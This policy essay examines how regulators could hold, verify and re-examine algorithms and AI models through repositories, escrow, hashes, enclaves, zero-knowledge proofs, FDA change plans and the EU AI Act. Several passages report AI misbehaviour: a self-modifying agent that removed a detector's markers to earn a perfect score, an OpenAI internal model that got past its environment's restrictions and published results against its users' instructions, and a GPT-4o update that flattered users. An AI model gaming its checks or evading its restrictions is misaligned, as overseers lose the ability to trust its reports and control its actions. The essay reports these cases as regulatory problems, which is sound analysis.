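It is unclear whether the article covers a model's weights. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". Weights are numbers that a program uses while following such steps. A government could argue that it may demand the weights freely, and a developer could answer that the code is useless without them.

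The three countries began a joint review of the agreement in 2026. By July, ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* had found no published American or Mexican proposal covering the whole digital chapter. It listed a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible change, so the gap may close.

### One store, many secrets

Even if the law allows a repository, someone may break into it. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance of having their algorithm stolen in a given year. On average, one algorithm would be stolen each year. A central store holding copies of all 100, with the same 1% chance of a break-in, would add another loss a year on average, but a single break-in would expose all 100 algorithms at once. To add only a tenth as much risk, the store would need to reduce its annual chance of a break-in to 0.1%.

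Government agencies have not always kept sensitive data secure. Giancarlo cited the Office of Personnel Management, which handles records on federal employees and lost 21.5 million of them in an intrusion that lasted a year. The office failed a security audit six months after discovering the breach. He also cited a banking regulator whose employee had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives before retiring and could no longer find the drives.

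A break-in at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, is a closer parallel because the thieves wanted commercial secrets. In 2016 hackers got into EDGAR, the system through which listed companies file their reports, and took financial results not yet published. According to the SEC's later lawsuit, traders used them to make at least $4.1 million.

Weights also leak when developers share them with people they trust. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA language models to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download.

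The most detailed public assessment of the problem is still *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of security. No developer could then reach the highest level, which would withstand the most capable states, and the researchers expected this to take years of further investment. Anthropic tightened its security in 2025 but still excluded determined attacks by states from the threats it claimed to stop.

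Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping weights on as few systems as possible, and a repository would add one more. But because a government repository would not need to serve millions of customers, it could stay disconnected from the internet and be guarded like military secrets, which would make it harder to steal from than a live service. Examiners would then have to work inside the building, and owners would have to deliver every update by hand.

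Size provides some protection for the largest models. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte. If the network lets out only a megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy them, and somebody might notice in that time. The same limit would give smaller algorithms almost no protection. A thief could copy YouTube's ranker, with its ten thousand or so weights, in a fraction of a second.

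Some algorithms need less protection than this. X published its multipliers in August 2026, so it evidently did not value secrecy above openness. A regulator could reasonably store a benefits formula on an ordinary government server and refuse to hold a leading model's weights at all.

### Escrow and reading rooms

Owners could leave their algorithms with an independent escrow agent, who would release them only under agreed conditions. Businesses already use escrow so they can maintain a program if its supplier goes bankrupt. A regulator might require a court order before the agent releases any code.

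A good agent can check that a deposit is complete by building the working program from it, but cannot tell whether the owner runs that version. An agent who served every company would be as attractive to thieves as a government store. One remedy is to encrypt each deposit and divide the key among the agent, the regulator and a court, so that opening it requires any two of the three.

The mathematics is simple. Suppose the key is 7. The owner draws a line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step, and gives each holder one point on it: a height of 10 at step one, 13 at step two and 16 at step three. Any two points determine the line, so two holders together can trace it back to 7. Someone who steals a single point learns nothing, because lines through that point can start at any height. (Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a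 clock.)

Escrow works for files of any size, and a terabyte of weights fits on one ordinary hard drive. Ownership is a more serious obstacle than size. In 2005 North Carolina required makers of voting machines to put their source code in escrow. Diebold, a large manufacturer, pulled out of the state, saying it could not deposit software belonging to other companies. Giancarlo raised the same problem about trading firms, many of which used programs from suppliers who had already refused to share their code.

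In a reading room, examiners inspect the algorithm on site and leave without a copy. Britain has used one since 2010 for equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. At a centre in Banbury, engineers employed by Huawei but vetted by the British government read the company's source code and looked for weaknesses. They found many, but in 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that the engineers still could not confirm that the code they read was the code running in British networks.

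A reading room for a trained model would need computers that could run it, since nobody can learn much by reading its weights. The EU's rules on general-purpose models already allow examiners to work on the developer's machines. This method works for models of any size, because a developer can let examiners run any model that it can run itself. However, the published examples mostly concern ordinary software, and the examiners have to trust machines that the developer controls.

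### A fingerprint instead of a file

A regulator can deal with part of the Huawei problem by holding a hash, the kind of digital signature that Nevada's inspectors use. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 64-character hash from a file of any size. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a long and unpredictable file from its hash.

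Suppose a platform lodges the hash of its settings file on 1 February and keeps the file. In March, parents complain that the feed is pushing dieting videos at their children, and an investigator demands the February file. She calculates its hash and compares it with the one lodged. If they match, she can be confident that nobody has altered the file since. If an engineer had changed one multiplier from 13.5 to 13.4 to make the company look better, the hashes would differ.

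A hash of a very short file can reveal its contents. If the file contained only one multiplier between 0 and 100, with one decimal place, a thief could hash all 1,001 possible values and see which one matched. The owner can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

Hashing works on the largest models available. Hugging Face displays SHA-256 hashes for the weight files that people upload, including those of Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. If the CFTC had asked its 120 firms to lodge a hash every evening, a year's hashes would have fitted on a thumb drive, and losing the drive would have revealed none of the firms' strategies.

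A hash proves only that a file has not changed since the hash was lodged. It does not show what the algorithm does or whether the owner ever used it. The owner could also lodge a hash and then delete the file, so the law would have to punish owners who cannot produce the file.

### Secure enclaves

An enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted so that even the person who runs the machine cannot read them. It could let a regulator test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the developer the tests.

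The developer and the regulator first agree on a program that will run the tests and report only certain results. The chip loads that program, calculates its hash and signs the hash with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in. Each side checks the signature and confirms that the hash belongs to the agreed program. The developer sends the key to its encrypted weights, and the regulator sends its encrypted test questions, only after these checks succeed. The program then runs the tests and sends out the scores.

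This proves that the agreed program ran on the weights the developer supplied. If the developer had also lodged a hash of its live model, the program could check the weights against it. The enclave cannot show that customers are using the same model unless the live service runs in enclaves too. It also suits fixed tests better than open-ended investigation, because an examiner who wants to follow up an unexpected result needs permission to run a new program.

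Enclaves can already run large language models. In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion weights on Nvidia chips and found that the protection slowed most queries by less than 7%. Commercial services have since used enclaves to run DeepSeek R1, an openly available model with 671 billion weights.

The main weakness of trusted execution environments is that someone with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat the protection. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems. With those keys, they could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. A developer that owned the machine might fake a test this way, and if the regulator owned it, a corrupt official might steal the weights. Keeping the machine in a guarded building that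 neither side can enter alone would reduce both risks.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. The algorithm's owner first lodges a commitment, similar to a hash, to the model's weights. When the model scores a post, the owner's computer turns every step of the calculation into equations and produces a short proof that they all hold for the committed weights. The regulator's computer checks the proof by testing random combinations of the equations. A false step would almost certainly make the check fail, yet the regulator learns nothing about the weights beyond what the score reveals.

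A platform could use such proofs to show that it ranked two politicians' posts with the same model. Unlike an enclave, this method does not require trusting a chip. But a proof does not establish that the inputs were genuine or that the model's objective is good.

Producing the proofs takes far more computing than running the model. One of the largest published demonstrations, zkLLM (2024), by Haochen Sun and colleagues, handled language models with 13 billion weights and took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run. That is practical for an occasional audit, but not for every answer a chatbot gives. Proofs are more promising for recommenders. Daniel Kang and colleagues have produced them for the type of network that Twitter used to rank posts, and YouTube's final ranker is smaller still, though it relies on predictions from much larger models.

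Proving how a company trained a model is even harder. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

An examiner who suspects that a feed favours paying subscribers can ask for a proof that it ignores who has paid. But an examiner who does not yet know what is wrong with the feed will have to inspect the algorithm itself, either in a reading room or using her own copy.

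## Whether an examination stays valid when the system changes

A company may change its algorithm before an examiner finishes examining it. If an examination takes 90 days and the company releases an update every 14 days, the verdict will apply to a version that is six updates old. A regulator that examined every version would have six or seven examinations of the same algorithm under way at any time. If it instead made the company wait for a verdict before releasing each update, the company could release about four updates a year, and a fix for a security hole might take three months to reach users.

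Whether an examination's findings stay valid depends on what has changed in the system. A new colour scheme does not affect a finding about the ranking formula, but other changes can invalidate it immediately.

### Kinds of change

The most familiar kind of change is an update the developer chooses to make. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Its usual tests and a trial on a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. An examiner's report approving the March version would still have been accurate about that version, but the April version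 had a different objective function.

A second kind of change is retraining on new data. YouTube retrains its ranker continuously, and most of the resulting changes are probably small. But if a video site moved its satisfaction survey to the end of each video, the model that predicts satisfaction would no longer be trained on responses from people who stopped halfway. Without any change to the ranker's code, the model might then give high scores to videos that please a few viewers and bore the rest.

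A system that learns during use adjusts its own weights without its developer starting a new round of training. Researchers have built language models that do something close to this. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT published SEAL, a method by which a model reads a passage, writes its own notes and trains itself on them. Its score on questions about the passages, answered from memory, rose from about 33% to 47%, but it tended to forget earlier material as it learned more. Commercial products are usually more fixed. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, makers generally lock their devices' models once a regulator has authorised them.

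Memory and tools can change what a system does without changing its weights, so a hash of the weights would not detect the difference. Since 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations, so the same model may answer the same question differently in March and in June. Tools make errors more consequential. A chatbot that misunderstands a question about a bank transfer gives bad advice, but the same chatbot with access to the account could send the money.

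Some research systems also rewrite their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, is a coding agent that proposes a change to its own program, tests the new version on programming problems and keeps working versions as starting points for further changes. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on a set of real software faults rose from 20% to 50%. It is arguably type 4 under the wording of Tutt's scale, though it changed only the instructions and tools around its language model.

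One of Zhang's experiments should worry a regulator more than the rise in the score. The researchers asked the system to fix its habit of claiming to have run tests that it had not run. One version got a perfect mark by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on.

AI systems also help to build their successors. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, had found a way to cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before early 2025, according to Scientific American. The magazine also quotes Anthropic's caveat that self-improvement without people is "not inevitable" and has not arrived.

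The 80% figure comes from Anthropic itself and measures who typed the code, not who decided what it should do. The more immediate problem for an examiner is speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. More code does not necessarily mean more releases, but if updates also came eight times as often, a 90-day examination would span 51 of them.

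A model can also influence its successor through training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a model could pass on a preference for owls through lists of numbers. They had the model write the lists, removed anything suspicious and trained a second model on what was left. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. An examiner who read all of that training data would have found nothing about owls. The preference was passed on only when both models had started from the same original, or nearly the same one.

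### The FDA's change plan

Medical regulators have the most developed answer to the problem of systems that change after they are examined. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A maker that wants to change it significantly generally has to file again. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA suggested approving a device and its planned changes together.

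Congress wrote change plans into law in December 2022. The FDA published draft advice to makers in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), came out in August 2025. A change plan is optional, and makers can still file a new application for each change.

The plan has three parts, which FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out in detail. The maker first lists the changes it intends to make. It says how often they will happen, whether software or a person will put them into effect, and whether every device will change in the same way. (If each hospital's copy adapts to local patients, a single product can become hundreds of slightly different ones.)

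The second part is a protocol for making each change. It covers where new data will come from, how the maker will retrain the model, what tests the new version must pass and how users will hear about it. The maker must keep the test data away from the people developing the model. If a new version fails for reasons the maker cannot resolve, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. In the last part, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

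A plan cannot cover changes to a device's intended use. It also cannot cover most changes to the conditions or patients the device is meant for, because the FDA would struggle to judge them in advance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), lawyers who summarised the current version, stress that a maker must carry out even a listed change exactly as the plan describes. A maker that departs from its plan may have to apply again, and the FDA can seize devices or go to court. Changing the plan itself usually also requires a new application.

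### A permitted update and a forbidden one

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under the plan in this example, the maker may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies it catches stays within a set margin of the original model's.

The agency leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the original catches 95% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points. The maker retrains the model and tests it on 1,400 recorded emergencies. It catches 94.6% of them, with a 95% confidence interval from 93.4% to 95.8%, and false alarms fall sharply. Because the bottom of that interval is above 93%, the maker can release the update without asking anyone. It only has to document the change, update the labelling and tell the hospitals. With the same 94.6% on only 300 emergencies,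 the interval would have been 92.0% to 97.2%, and the plan would not have allowed the release.

In the forbidden case, retraining gives the model an unplanned ability. It still catches as many emergencies, but it can now also predict some before they begin. If the maker wants to advertise this, it must first file a new application, because the plan includes no test of how good the predictions are.

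The agency's other examples draw the line in similar places.

| Hypothetical device | Update allowed under its plan | Update that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Running on more phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving results directly to patients |
| Software that suggests ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
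| Software that spots misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Catching more misplaced tubes | Looking for collapsed lungs in the same X-rays |
| Imaging system that highlights possible cancers | Working faster with the same accuracy | Use with a different dose of the imaging drug |

Makers have also used plans for real updates. Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under the plan the FDA had authorised with the original product. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the old one, on patients whose data had not been used to train it, and do no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

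Few makers have adopted predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher rate for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, which still leaves about five in six without a plan. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because together they would leave just 15 plans for 2023 and 2025 combined.

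Dabek and colleagues could not say what was holding makers back. One possibility is that a plan requires a lot of work on changes the maker may never make, while the ordinary route is familiar. The public also learns less from the plans than it could. Only 72% of the plans Dabek's team found reported all four elements it looked for, and about a tenth reported no list of changes at all, though the files the agency reviewed may have contained more.

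### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Before selling one, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines a change as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

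A company that sells a program for grading school essays could therefore retrain it every summer on new essays without a new assessment, if its original technical documents described the retraining and the expected effect on performance. If the company adapted the program to screen job applicants, it would need a new assessment. An unforeseen change that affected neither the program's purpose nor its compliance would not be substantial.

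*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe planned changes for the exception to apply. A company might write that it will "retrain the model periodically to improve accuracy" and claim that this covers almost any change. The FDA's reviewers would reject a plan that vague. Under the Act, though, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself for most kinds of high-risk system, so an official may not read the plan until something has gone wrong.

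Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model usually takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This threshold is easy to measure and spares thousands of small developers those duties, but it is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. The researchers who planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of Llama used far less than a third of the computing power that Meta had spent on training it.

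### When nobody can list the changes

A change plan works for the intensive-care monitor because its maker knows what it wants to improve and how to measure it. In a 2024 draft quoted by King & Spalding, the FDA asks makers to include "only a few, specific modifications" and rejects catalogues of everything they might do. A short list limits how many versions of a device are possible. If a maker can adopt or skip each of five changes independently, the device can have 32 versions. With 20 changes there are more than a million, and nobody could assess how all the changes would work together.

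A recommender is a harder case, though a plan could still cover some of its changes. A platform might get approval to retrain its ranker every day on the same kinds of data and to adjust its existing multipliers within fixed limits. X's decision to start counting how long people spend on a post would fall outside such a plan, because it added something new to the objective function.

The limits need care because small changes compound. By one user's reading, X increased its penalty for "not interested" by exactly 10% twice in 2026. If a plan allowed changes of up to 10% at a time, eight updates could more than double a multiplier without breaking the rule. The FDA's guidance avoids this problem by having makers compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version.

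The platform would also need a pass mark for its tests. A pass mark is easier to set for a medical device, because doctors can find out later whether a patient's condition was unstable. For a feed, a regulator might have to settle for a test as narrow as the "not interested" one.

The method fails almost completely for general-purpose models. Their developers train them to get better at many things at once and often discover what a new version can do by trying it. In the monitor example, the FDA can require a new application because the maker wants to claim a new ability, but a chatbot's users find new abilities whether or not the company has claimed them. If a plan were narrow enough to review, it would exclude most of what the developer does next. To make the plan broad enough to be useful, the regulator would have to come close to approving models that do not exist yet.

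FDA officials have acknowledged the difficulty. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for device makers, they confirmed that change plans can cover generative AI but had no specific recommendations for it. Later that year, in *FDA Perspective*, a presentation about mental health chatbots, Guerrieri (2025) listed as an open question how specific planned changes could be "given the nature of the technology".

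### Monitoring after approval

A regulator that cannot predict the changes could watch for their effects instead, but accident reports alone would not be enough. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of harmful events cannot capture a gradual decline in a model's performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event. If software that reads scans goes from missing 5 tumours in 100 to missing 8, no single doctor is likely to notice.

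Continuous monitoring would mean running the same tests on the live system repeatedly. For a video site, the regulator might create a fixed set of invented viewers and record what share of their recommendations concern dieting. If the share is normally 4% and the regulator collects 500 recommendations a day, chance will often move the result by about 0.9 percentage points, so a rise to 5% would be hard to see. With 10,000 a day, chance typically moves it by about 0.2 points, and the same rise would be easy to see.

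The regulator would then need a rule for when a change is large enough to reopen the examination. Suppose it tracks 50 measures a day and sets each alarm so that chance triggers it one day in a hundred. It would get about 180 false alarms a year. If it sets each alarm so that chance triggers it one day in 100,000, false alarms fall to about one every five or six years. With these stricter alarms and 10,000 recommendations a day, it would still detect the rise from 4% to 5% on most days.

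An alarm can go off even if the algorithm hasn't changed. In January, for example, the site's users may upload more videos about dieting. The regulator could check by running an older version of the algorithm on the same videos and the same invented viewers. If the old version also recommends more dieting videos, the larger supply is probably responsible. If it doesn't, the company should explain the difference. Being able to run this test is one of the better practical reasons to keep copies of algorithms. The company could hold the copies itself if the law required it to preserve them.

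Like other testing, monitoring covers only what somebody chose to measure, and a system might recognise the invented viewers. It also detects changes only after they have affected users. According to Guerrieri, the FDA was still asking the public in late 2025 how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and what should trigger a response.

Some changes deserve a new examination before anyone has measured their effects. Examples include a new term in the objective function, access to new tools, and a new group of users, such as children. Companies know about these changes in advance and could report each in a sentence. Gilbert and colleagues' Reward Reports would already contain most of this information.

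### Limits on self-modification

The simplest limit on changes to a model is to lock it after approval, as makers of medical devices generally do. The FDA does not rule out devices that update themselves, but it suggests that makers set limits on the updates. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* interprets the current guidance as giving no blanket permission for autonomous learning or for replacing a model at will.

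For a recommender, software could enforce a boundary automatically. The ranker might retrain itself every night, but a separate program would test each new version and restore the previous one if any result fell outside the approved range. That would work for any harm that shows up in a test within a few hours, but it would do little about harms that build up over months.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect mark suggests that a law on self-modification should first prevent a system from editing its tests, its logs or the program that restores its old version. These should be kept on machines the system cannot reach, under the control of someone other than the team that benefits from a good result.

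A general ban on systems that alter their own code would be much harder to apply. Read literally, it might stop Anthropic's engineers from using Claude to fix a fault in the software that runs Claude. Requiring a named person to approve each change would be more practical, but approval becomes a formality if that person has more code to review than anyone could read. With eight times as much code per engineer, that is a real possibility. Anthropic writes that securing and monitoring AI systems will matter much more if they become able to build their successors entirely.

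### Use inside the company before release

The changes discussed so far happen after release. A developer may also use a powerful model internally for months before release, and a duty to lodge algorithms at release would not cover that use.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model that could work on a problem alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI let some employees use the model under monitoring, it behaved in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it got past the restrictions on its environment and published its results on a public website, although its users had told it to share them only inside the company.

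OpenAI suspended access and turned the incidents into new tests. It had found that its models tended to lose track of their instructions in long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that each look harmless can together lead to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier failures. The new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the company judged those they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and has reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

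Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for most of this, and the company could choose which incidents to describe. But the account doesn't make the company's tests look good. It also shows that an examination can stop being valid even if the system isn't updated, because behaviour that never appears in a one-hour test may appear on the third day of a session.

The following month, after agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

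Some rules now cover developers' internal use of their models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. If a model is updated every fortnight, successive summaries will again be about six versions apart.

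Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply once a developer puts a model on the market. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, which may be well before release. But the Act's preamble indicates that a model used purely for internal processes generally falls outside the rules if it is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. Duties under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would begin earliest, when a developer takes steps towards a training run.

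A duty to lodge a model before employees may use it would close the gap, but it would fill the central store with the weights of models abandoned before release. It could also remove a source of evidence. OpenAI discovered its model's persistence by letting a few people use it under observation, and it argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the failure of its own tests supports it.

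A narrower duty would begin when a developer gives an unreleased model access to real systems, such as the developer's codebase or the internet. The developer would notify the regulator, file a hash of the model's weights, keep the model and its logs, and report promptly if it had to suspend access. An inspector could then compare the earlier model with the repaired one and check for herself whether the new safeguards catch what the old tests missed.

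## How algorithms already in use could be brought in

When any duty to lodge algorithms took effect, thousands of algorithms would already be in use. A regulator would first have to identify them, which governments have found hard to do even for the ones they use themselves.

### Finding them

In August 2017 James Vacca, a member of New York's city council, proposed that city agencies publish the source code of the algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. He had been unable to answer residents' questions about the results of such systems. By December the council had replaced the source code requirement with a task force (Richardson, 2019, *Confronting Black Boxes*). The task force had 18 months to recommend, among other things, how people could get an explanation of a decision and whether the city could archive its decision systems and their data, which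 would have created a small repository.

The task force never studied the systems because nobody would tell it what they were. The mayor's representatives said that compiling a list would be too exhaustive, according to a press report that Low (2019) reposted. Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) attributes the lack of information to agencies' habit of keeping their suppliers' technology secret. S.T.O.P. (2019), a New York group that campaigns against surveillance, reports that members confirmed at a public forum in April 2019, more than a year after the law passed, that they still had no list.

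Members were also still struggling to define what they were looking for. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) eventually described such systems as tools that help agencies make decisions about services and resources. This definition is sensible but broad. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* points out that even an Excel formula could have life-altering effects if an agency used it to decide who qualifies for a benefit. A list that includes every spreadsheet may never be finished, but leaving spreadsheets out will miss some harmful algorithms.

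After the task force reported, the mayor created a post for an official to manage the city's algorithms. S.T.O.P.'s *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) objected that the official was not guaranteed a full list of them and did not yet have a budget. A 2022 city law required agencies to report their tools every year.

The Netherlands has got much further. Its government opened a public register of official algorithms in 2022, and Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,421 descriptions in April 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025. Many of the algorithms are simple, such as a decision tree that helps health inspectors choose which new care providers to look at first.

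Just over 500 organisations take part, with an average of fewer than three algorithms each. That is implausibly low for a city or a ministry. In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, many municipal bodies had only a limited view of how many algorithms they used. The authority calls knowing this a basic condition of democratic control (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). By mid-2025, the tax office had counted 84 algorithms with a significant effect on people and dealt with 39 of them, according to a ministry letter copied on berthub.eu.

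Dutch law still does not require registration. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a minister's letter to the lower house of parliament, rejects a legal duty for the time being. The minister preferred to rely on departments' promises and asked government auditors to check whether the entries were accurate and complete.

Auditors have found many shortcomings in the algorithms that such entries describe. The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit, examined nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet its standards. In June 2026 it answered questions about iTrechter, a profiling system that the police use. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) records that the police had never carried out a data protection assessment of the system and had taken no measures against indirect discrimination.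 Parts of the software were so old that the police could not always show that it followed ordinary security principles.

Britain made its transparency records compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that the public site had only 33 of them by January 2025. An earlier National Audit Office survey had counted 74 uses of AI already running in the 87 government bodies that replied.

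The American federal government lists far more, because a 2020 executive order required most agencies to publish inventories of their uses of AI. The combined list had more than 1,700 entries in December 2024. But when the Government Accountability Office checked an earlier round, only 5 of the 20 agencies that had reported uses had given complete information about each one. The inventories also omit the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Since they cover only AI, a program like Robodebt, which only divided a year's income by 26, might not appear.

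All four governments mainly asked the users of algorithms to report their own use. A central body could check the answers against purchasing records, because even an agency that has forgotten about a program may still be paying for it. Checking private companies would be harder, because outsiders don't have their invoices. Complaints from customers and rejected applicants would help, as would rewards for employees who report unlisted systems.

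### Exempt them, wait for a change, or set a date

A legislature can permanently exempt algorithms already in use, exempt them until they change, or give their owners a deadline for submitting them. McKernon and colleagues chose the first option for their register, setting its thresholds above the models then in use. This avoids a backlog, and it is tolerable for a register of the most capable models because newer models soon replace them. It would be a poor choice for a points formula that a court might use for thirty years.

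Article 111 of the EU's AI Act combines the other two approaches. The EU rewrote part of the article in July 2026, when it postponed the duties on high-risk systems, but did not change the date for older general-purpose models.

| What is already in use | On the market or in service before | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
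| Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or grading exams | 2 December 2027 | Nothing new until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Nothing new until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The date above for that type | Compliance by 2 August 2030, even without a change |
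| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marking of their output by 2 December 2026 |

AI components of the EU's own large databases on borders and policing must comply with the AI Act by the end of 2030 if they were in service before August 2027. The Act's bans apply to all systems, regardless of when they entered service.

The exemption for high-risk systems applies to a design as a whole, including copies the provider has not yet sold. According to the amendment's preamble, if one unit was lawfully on the market before the cut-off, the provider can keep selling others of the same type and model. A company could therefore sell one copy of a hiring program to a private employer on 1 December 2027 and still be selling the same program in 2035 without meeting the new requirements.

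Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that an exempt system loses its exemption when it undergoes a substantial modification, which is also the test for when an assessed system needs a new assessment. But that test depends partly on whether the provider planned the change in its first assessment, and an exempt system has never had one. Its provider will presumably argue that yearly retraining is routine maintenance.

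Exempting old systems until they are changed also gives owners a reason not to change them. Suppose a company could earn an extra €150,000 by releasing a fairer and more accurate version of its hiring program, but would have to spend €200,000 to bring it up to the Act's standards. It would do better to keep selling the old version. If the old version also had to meet the standards by a fixed date, at the same cost, the company would have to spend the €200,000 either way and would earn €150,000 more by releasing the new one.

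Exempting algorithms already in use would give companies a reason not to update them. American power stations faced a similar incentive because the strictest limits in the Clean Air Act applied to new and substantially altered plants. In 1993 the economists Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue estimated that such rules had made utilities' equipment about three years older on average. A company that never updated a recommender would soon lose its users, so the exemption would mainly discourage changes to programs that can stay the same for years, such as a formula for screening tenants.

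Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of delay and exemption "a loophole", according to the website Agent Liability EU. He has a point about private systems, but the 2030 deadline closes much of the gap for public ones, which include many of the algorithms that people cannot avoid by going elsewhere. The late technical standards are a decent reason to give owners more time, since companies could hardly have built to them, but the Act sets no deadline for private systems that stay unchanged.

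### Old drugs and old chemicals

Regulators faced the same problem with drugs. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required drug makers to prove that their products were effective as well as safe. The law also covered drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, and gave their makers two years to find proof that they worked.

The FDA lacked the staff to judge thousands of old drugs, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences. Thirty panels of outside experts reviewed some 16,000 medical claims within about three years. Turning their opinions into legally binding decisions took far longer. Makers asked for hearings, and their drugs generally stayed on sale in the meantime. A public health association sued the FDA for delay, and in 1972 a court set the agency a timetable.

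By 1984 the review had covered 3,443 products. The FDA had found 2,225 effective and 1,051, almost a third, not effective, with 167 still undecided. Some of the ineffective products had been on the market for more than twenty years. This is the best evidence that reviewing old products is worthwhile, but the review had by then taken eighteen years, which is longer than most software lasts.

Two of the FDA's methods would suit algorithms. The FDA applied a finding about one drug to other makers' identical or closely similar drugs. A regulator could likewise examine a hiring program once, rather than separately for each of the hundred employers that use it. In 1973 the Supreme Court also allowed the FDA to refuse a hearing to a maker that had no proper trials to present. Similarly, an owner who cannot produce any tests of an algorithm should not be able to delay a decision by asking for time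 to argue.

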